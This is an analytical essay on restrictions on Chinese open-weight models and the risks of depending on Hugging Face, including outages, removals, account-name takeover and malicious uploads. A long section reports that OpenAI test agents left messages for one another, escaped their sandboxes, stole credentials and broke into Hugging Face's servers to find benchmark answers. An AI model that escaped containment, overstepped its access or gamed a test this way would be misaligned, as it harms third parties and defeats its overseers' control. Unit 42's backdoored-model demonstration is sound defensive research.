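- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered the liability order, under which US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
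- The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Axios' sources say that officials who feared stifling innovation killed all four. Reuters' sources differ somewhat on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) dates the approval to 2025. If both accounts are accurate, the plan for DeepSeek was paused rather than abandoned, and the administration could revive it whenever relations with China worsened.

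That June, the Pentagon did add Alibaba, which makes Qwen and runs ModelScope, to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The list mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't stop anyone from downloading Qwen.

Kimi K3 revived the broader plans. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and its weights on 27 July. It was cheap and scored close to the best American models. Within a week several senior officials had accused Moonshot of copying American technology, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), by a security columnist, said it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List. Four months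 later Reuters found that officials had "stopped short" of punishing any Chinese AI company over its models.

In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can volunteer their closed AI models for government testing before release. The administration did not plan to publish the text, but Axios reports that it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Kimi K3, and that officials were still negotiating any restrictions on Chinese models separately.

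The mildest idea so far would require US companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters reported on 20 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Three sources described it to Reuters as a way to discourage use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb replied that it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers.

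The binding measures that month concerned chips. A rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the computing provider Megaspeed to the Entity List over suspected chip smuggling (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*). These steps may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they do not remove any model already on a host.

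### China's limits on its own models

In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, both closed and open. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks had no timeline and might lead to nothing.

A formal proposal followed on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them banned and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

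The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could therefore keep using a model that runs in China, but handing over the technology itself would need clearance, a requirement that bears directly on open weights.

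Some of the criteria depend on what a model can do. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3, which is good at both tasks, was already available for download. Other criteria depend on training data. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes a ban on exporting large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrictions on models of any size trained on "important data".

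This description of the data rules comes from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, not from a statute. The account also says that most AI technology can still be exported freely, and that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, have already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. If this is accurate, China intends to let developers keep publishing weights but to decide which models they can release.

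Legal scholars in China had made similar proposals. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to file paperwork for ordinary open models, would need a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle could not openly release models that bear on national security.

China has good reasons not to go much further. Its developers have far less computing power than American ones, and open weights let programmers around the world improve their models. Open weights also bring in foreign customers. A product director at Zhipu said in 2025 that the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, because people there wouldn't accept access through Zhipu's servers.

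A Chinese limit would bind developers before they upload a model, so it could be much more effective than any American order to a host. Neither Hugging Face nor the US government would have a say in it. The draft's treatment of ModelScope is less clear, because a file on a server in China is effectively exported as soon as someone abroad downloads it. The Chinese government could require ModelScope to serve some models only inside China, but users could pass the files on.

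### The dispute over copying and security

American officials cite copying as one reason to act. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale covert distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The administration accepts ordinary distillation, which many developers use to make small models from large ones, but treats covert, large-scale distillation as theft. Moonshot denies the charge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has no obvious reason to defend Moonshot, also doubts that distillation explains the model's performance.

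*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that national security powers are the wrong remedy even if the charge is true. A company that believes someone stole its intellectual property can complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can keep infringing products out of the country. A complaint would force the accuser to produce evidence, which a sanctions order would not do in the same way. But the accuser would also have to show that the copying infringed a patent, copyright or trade secret, and whether training on a model's outputs does so is far from settled.

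The other official reason is security. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* collects the evidence from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China.

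The CrowdStrike result matters more to a company that runs the model on its own machines, because a firewall doesn't protect it from bad code it asks the model to write. The DeepSeek refusal test is weaker evidence of a problem specific to Chinese models, because anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open American model. Kimi K3 scored well below the leading closed models on hacking in a joint British and American evaluation in July.

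Most of the industry opposes restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that other companies later joined, lists more than 250 signatories. It concedes that open weights carry real risks but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that competition lowers prices, and that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation abroad. It asks for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying and never mentions China. The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, which would have to carry out any restrictions. Many signatories also make money from hosting or running open models.

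At least one good example supports the letter's claim about defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with American closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence looked like hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Developers of closed models could fix this by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, so the example supports access for defenders more than it supports open weights as such.

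Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped the two companies two days before the letter's date, but OpenAI later signed. In a statement, Anthropic says that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It argues that banning US businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. It wants tighter chip controls, action against industrial distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

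Anthropic disputes the letter's optimism about defence. It argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. It wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

Critics doubt that this position is as neutral as it sounds. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that the distillation measures would in practice remove Chinese models and spare American and European ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, but its proposed tests would apply regardless of a model's origin, and they would be hard to rig in one company's favour if an independent body ran and published them.

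Both Just Security articles call for testing but differ on what should follow. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would admit any model, Chinese or American, that passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and withdraw it if later tests found a problem. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would use test results to justify restrictions. It expects that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing, partly because its tests would also measure alignment with Chinese state ideology. The choice of tests could therefore decide the outcome in advance, because a test for hacking ability treats GLM-5.3 and an equally capable American model alike, while the models that fail a test for Communist Party talking points will mostly be Chinese.

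Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, a failed test can only keep US hosts and companies from offering the model. To prevent the release, American testers would need the weights beforehand, and Moonshot has no duty to supply them. Anthropic accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China. It thinks such testing is possible for biological weapons, which threaten both China and the US.

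### Free speech

US courts have not decided whether weights are speech. If they are, a rule that requires a licence before publication would be very hard to defend under the First Amendment. In arguments submitted to NTIA, several groups compared weights to software, because some courts have treated source code as protected expression. The Abundance Institute argued that weights, like compiled code, communicate information to a computer and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

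The main precedent is weaker than people often suggest. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Bernstein could also argue that programmers read source code to learn how a method works, whereas nobody reads a model's 750 billion parameters. But researchers do study parameters with software, and the repository around them contains descriptions and instructions that are speech under any interpretation.

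*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court has required safeguards such as short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. These would also benefit hosts, since an indefinite wait for a licence has much the same effect as a ban.

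Rules based on foreign origin also raise First Amendment questions. Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but an American host and its American users do. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The ruling is a strong precedent for restricting a foreign product through the companies that distribute it. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users, and a model running on the user's own computer collects no data for China. To restrict such a model, a government would need a different reason, such as the model's hacking ability, and evidence for it.

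Sanctions usually rest on the 1977 emergency powers act, which doesn't let the president regulate trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Moonshot's American users could argue that model weights are information too. They might also make this argument against the supply-chain power, which comes partly from the same act.

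### Jurisdiction and the feasibility of a ban

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order would apply to it. If the order covered only downloads by people in the United States, Hugging Face would have to check users' locations, and users could get around the check with a VPN. If the order barred American companies from hosting the model at all, users outside the United States would lose the repository too. Many of them would go to ModelScope, so a US rule meant to reduce Chinese influence would increase a Chinese company's share of the world's downloads.

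Checking nationality would be harder still. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department later reversed its decision, but an article in Lawfare argues that the order damaged foreign trust in American AI companies and that this trust will be difficult to win back. Hugging Face knows much less about its users than Anthropic does, so it would probably also have to block everyone's access to any models covered by a similar order.

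In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. The answer depends largely on whose behaviour the ban has to change. Large companies are the easiest to reach. Airbnb gets its Chinese models through American providers and would almost certainly stop if the law required it. A few dozen inference services and cloud companies could drop Kimi K3 within days. Khawam argues that controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, and companies like these are the obvious candidates.

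Such restrictions mostly can't reach individuals and small firms that run models on their own machines. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that US officials accept that they can't realistically remove or block models people have already downloaded. A ban could make such use illegal, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find the file on a private server, and they might not recognise a retrained derivative under another name as Kimi.

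A national ban is a feasible way to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese models, but a much less feasible way to keep dangerous weights from criminals. Chinese models account for 45–46% of the enterprise traffic on OpenRouter, according to Open Source For You, and a ban would force those customers to switch to more expensive or less capable models. American open models include NVIDIA's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but Axios describes the strong alternatives as limited at best. The Atlantic Council argues that the government should "regulate conduct, not code", which would let these customers keep using Chinese models and target people who misuse a model. This would cost businesses much less, but it would come too late if the first attack were catastrophic.

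## What developers gain and risk by relying on one host

A company can lose access to a model without any government ban. The publisher may delete it, the host may go offline, or someone may replace the files with something harmful. These risks, and the benefits of using a large host, differ between people who publish models and people who build on them.

### Publishers

Hugging Face gives publishers free delivery, gating and a large audience. It also gives them download counts, which research groups can show to funders and start-ups can show to investors. These counts are incomplete because downloads of a compressed copy in someone else's repository are counted separately.

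In return, publishers accept rules that the host can change and enforce on its own. In the forum thread *Need Help*, a user reports being locked out of an account. A reply suggests that experiments with web apps can resemble the abuse that platforms watch for. It also explains how to download the user's public repositories without logging in, which works only while they are still visible. A publisher with no other copy of a private repository would have to wait for the company to respond.

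Publishers also depend on the host for uploads, which can fail while downloads continue. Hugging Face's *Scheduled maintenance* (2026) warned that uploads would fail for five to ten minutes on 2 September, which people downloading models would not have noticed.

### People who build on models

Developers who use other people's models get a large catalogue and software that can load most of it. In June 2026, Hugging Face also added a search filter that shows only the models that fit a particular processor (Hugging Face, 2026), so someone with a laptop no longer has to work out which of several compressed versions will run on it.

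Developers also get updates with no effort, because the standard library fetches the latest version of a model by default. If a publisher corrects a faulty file overnight, programs that load the model by name can pick up the correction the next morning, but they can pick up a new mistake the same way.

Many people rely on a host without knowing it. A hospital might buy software that downloads a model from Hugging Face, using a name the supplier wrote into the code years ago. Nobody at the hospital would know about this dependence until the download failed.

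### Outages

Most outages at Hugging Face are short and affect only some users. On 13 April 2026, some large downloads stalled for about five and a half hours. Hugging Face (2026) traced the problem to a Google Cloud region in the central United States. The company's 2024 description of its delivery network mentioned only Amazon, so it has evidently added a second supplier. A fault at one supplier therefore need not stop everyone's downloads.

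Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*, which collects Hugging Face's status notices, lists 31 incidents since April 2026 that typically lasted three hours. The longest was in September, when some users in Asia had slow downloads for almost three days. The connection between cloud regions had lost capacity, so files without a temporary copy in Singapore downloaded more slowly. This probably affected obscure models most. Hugging Face's *Degraded performance* (2026) reported another slowdown in Singapore on 13 November.

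A host's status page can fail to show problems. On 13 July, users in the forum thread *"Access Denied" trying to download any model* could not download public models, including some they had downloaded before. One user made 72 requests for parts of the same file. All 44 requests sent through one delivery route succeeded and all 28 sent through another failed, so the users' accounts were probably not the cause. That user found no matching notice on the status page. Hugging Face expelled intruders from its systems the same day, as described below, but nobody has shown that the two events were connected.

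A few hours without downloads hardly affect someone who already has the files, but they can seriously disrupt a company whose servers download a model every time they start. The company can't replace a failed server or add new ones until the host recovers.

### Removal by a publisher or host

In late August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its Hugging Face repositories, including the original repository of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. It gave no public explanation. The model was almost two years old, and many scripts and tutorials pointed to that repository. Programs that had saved the files could keep working, but new installations failed.

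The model was not at risk of being lost, because its licence allowed people to share it and many had copies. Some soon uploaded it again under other accounts, but everyone who relied on the old address had to find a copy, decide whether to trust a stranger's upload, and edit their code.

A host can quickly remove a whole category of files from many publishers at once. 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people after it changed its rules in May 2025, though few businesses probably depended on them.

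### Changed files and licences

A publisher can replace a model's files without changing the model's name. A company that tested the model in March may be running a different one in April, and its test results may no longer apply. The repository records the change, but a company whose software automatically downloads the latest version may not know to check the history.

Licences can change too. When the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it required businesses to pay royalties once their revenue from the model passed a threshold. Within about a week it switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires no payment. The institute announced this openly, and users benefited. A change to stricter terms would be more awkward. A publisher usually can't withdraw an open licence from people who already have the files, but those users might need to prove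 which licence applied when they downloaded them, and few people save a copy of the terms.

### Malicious files

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter project. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and had briefly topped the site's list of trending models, according to AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026). Its files installed a program that stole browser passwords and login sessions.

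There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated programs download files without running them, and an attacker can use such programs to raise a repository's ranking. Victims also had to run a script by hand instead of loading the model in the usual way. Still, the case shows that popularity is a poor sign of safety, since anyone who relied on it to choose the top result would have picked the fake.

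### Abandoned account names

Programs identify a model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that used those names would download it.

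Users may get no warning when a stranger takes over a publisher's old account name. If the publisher deleted its models along with its account, downloads fail, and someone will probably investigate. But if the publisher first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and everything appears to work. The redirection stops when a stranger registers the old name and creates a model at the old address, and users then receive the stranger's model. A company that buys a competitor, moves its models and deletes the old account could expose every customer still using the old address.

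Unit 42 found models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues whose Hugging Face publishers no longer existed. It registered some of the publishers' names and uploaded harmless models containing a backdoor under them. When the team deployed these models through the catalogues, it gained access to the computing environments that ran them. Google's catalogue still marked such models as verified. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers had disappeared. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to names that anyone could claim, and no single company can check them all.

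### How OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems on which all of Hugging Face's repositories depend. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. OpenAI did not know at the time what the agents were doing.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public models have, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month.

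OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how this isolation failed. The sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. From May, agents used it to leave messages for one another, and later found flaws in it that gave them internet access. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI's security staff repaired and rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again.

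Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers.

- **9 July.** An agent took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. Other attacks started from there.
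- **10 July.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. All 14 allowed changes to the users' repositories.
- **11 July.** Agents exploited unknown flaws in the system that processes uploaded datasets, and began to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **12 July.** Agents collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services.
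- **13 July.** Hugging Face cut off their access.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's tests were still running, and the agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate. They linked the tests to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, informed the company, and published their findings on 21 July.

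The agents gained nothing from this. According to OpenAI, most already had the answer they needed. They had read that the test also checked how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the authorities. Delangue then said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

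### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was some search records and five datasets that appeared related to the test.

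The breach went further than that finding suggests. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the agents also accessed an internal database, production credentials and a stored secret containing 136 keys. OpenAI adds that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset, which leaked the owner's data.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has no evidence that the agents tampered with public models, datasets or web apps, and it checked its published software and found it clean. But Dubach notes that the agents had gained write access to some code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked some of what they tried, though the outcome also depended on the agents' aim, which was to find test answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives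 us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

A criminal with the same access might have behaved very differently. Changing one popular model would affect the people who downloaded it. A hidden change to a library such as huggingface_hub could be worse, because it could reach people no matter which model they used.

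### Why investigators used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards of commercial models blocked much of its analysis of the attack. Forlini identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and decode data that the agents had disguised. Because the model ran locally, the logs, which contained working credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises others to test a suitable model and have it ready before an attack.

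OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the commercial models could do the work, but their providers couldn't check that the request was legitimate. As a solution, it proposes technical proof that logs come from the requester's own systems. OpenAI has since taken another approach by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This may work well for a famous company after a week of news coverage, but a small business attacked outside working hours would have a harder time getting approved.

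A local copy of a model is good insurance, but only for an organisation that can run it. Renting eight suitable GPUs costs about $24 an hour, which is cheap in an emergency, but it puts the logs on another company's machines. The organisation also has to download the model before an attack. Downloading 750 GB during one would take at least an hour and a half on a fast connection, and would depend on the host being available.

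### Is one large host more dangerous?

Concentrating models on one host makes a breach that exposes all of them far more likely, but it doesn't necessarily increase the average damage. Suppose each host has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If one host holds every model, there is a 2% chance that a breach exposes all of them. If ten hosts divide the models equally, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the models. The expected share exposed is 2% a year in both cases.

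A large host can also afford better security than a small one. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and expelled the agents within about two and a half days of their entry. But the agents had entered on a Saturday, and the company later added an alert that reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier system was slower. In 2024, Hugging Face had also suspected that someone had gained access to secrets that users had stored with their web apps (Dataconomy, 2024). NVIDIA's planned purchase could bring more money for security, but it would also make the platform part of a bigger target.

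Some of the weakness was on the users' side, because the 14 credentials were already public before any agent broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who found them could have changed those users' models. Publishers can reduce this risk with little effort by giving each program a token that works for only one repository and by cancelling tokens they no longer use.

### What each precaution prevents

The simplest precaution is to fix an exact version. Each version of a repository has an identifier that a program can use to request it instead of the latest version. The identifier depends on the contents, so if a stranger takes over the publisher's name, the requested version won't exist in the new repository, and the download will fail instead of fetching the stranger's files.

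Checking a file's hash reliably detects tampering only if an attacker couldn't also change the expected hash. Someone who broke into a host could replace both a model and the hash on its page, so users should record the hash when they first test the model or get it from the developer's own website.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A signature would expose a fake OpenAI repository if OpenAI signed its models and users knew its public key. But many publishers don't sign their files, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign files as the publisher.

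Safe file formats protect only against code that runs when a program opens a model file. Older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can run such code. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels, so opening it should not run any code. It would not have helped the victims in May 2026, who ran a separate script.

A private mirror on storage the user controls keeps working if the host fails or the publisher deletes the model, and it can also preserve the licence. Unit 42 recommends mirrors for sensitive systems, but only after a security scan, since a mirror copies any malicious files too. Publishers can also protect users by uploading to a second host, as Zhipu does with GLM-5.2. They then have to keep both copies up to date, and restricting access on one host achieves little if the other offers the same files without restrictions.

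| Precaution | Outage | Removal | Changed files | Malicious upload | Name takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| File hash | No | Checks a replacement copy | Yes | Only with the real model's hash | Yes |
| Signature | No | Checks a replacement copy | Unless the publisher made the change | Exposes impostors | Yes |
| Safe file format | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
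| Private mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second host | Yes | If only one host removes it | No | No | No |

Most users could guard against the most common failures by using a fixed version of the few models they depend on and keeping a private mirror of them. Neither step protects someone who chooses a malicious model in the first place, so users still need to check the publisher's identity.

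### The cost of a private mirror

Suppose a company wants to keep twenty models of 750 GB each, or 15 TB in total. At the $12 per terabyte per month that Hugging Face charges for extra public storage, this would cost:

15 × $12 = $180 a month, or $2,160 a year

Private storage with another supplier may cost more. At an illustrative $25 per terabyte, it would cost $375 a month, which is less than the price of 16 hours' rental of the eight GPUs needed to run one of the models.

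The first copy would take about 33 hours at one gigabit per second. Retrieving everything from cloud storage later would add $750 at a transfer charge of five cents per gigabyte. If publishers replaced half of the models each year and the company kept both versions, it would need another 7.5 TB annually, and each year's growth would add $90 to the monthly bill at the lower price.

Keeping local copies of models probably costs more in staff time than in storage. Someone has to scan new files, decide which updates to accept and test them. A company that skips this work may keep using a version with a fault that the publisher fixed months ago. Most small users don't need twenty large models, and a hobbyist can keep an 8-billion-parameter model on a USB stick.

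### How mirrors weaken removal

Any mirror that protects honest users also remains available after the original model is removed. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, thousands of programs could keep working because other people had copies. Those copies would also have kept the model available if Runway had deleted it because it was dangerous.

Hashes can help both hosts and users identify banned models. When users copied Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face, they gave many of them bland names such as "Test model". 404 Media obtained a list, held by researchers, of the deleted models and their hashes. A host, or someone looking for a particular model, could use such a list to recognise the right file despite its name.

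Private mirrors undermine a removal less than public ones do, because outsiders can't download from them. A bank that keeps GLM-5.3 on an internal server doesn't make the model available to criminals unless someone steals or leaks it. But the bank may never learn that a host has removed a file because it contained malware or broke the law. Hosts could help by publishing the hashes of files they remove for security reasons, so that companies could check their own storage. Publishing the hashes of models that generate illegal sexual content would be less wise, because the list could help people find them.

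Advice to keep local copies conflicts most with access control when the model is capable and general. Thousands of companies may have sensible reasons to store a model that is very good at programming, and if testers find six months later that it is also dangerously good at hacking, those companies will already have copies. The same advice does little to preserve an add-on that makes fake nudes of one woman, because hardly any business has a reason to mirror it.
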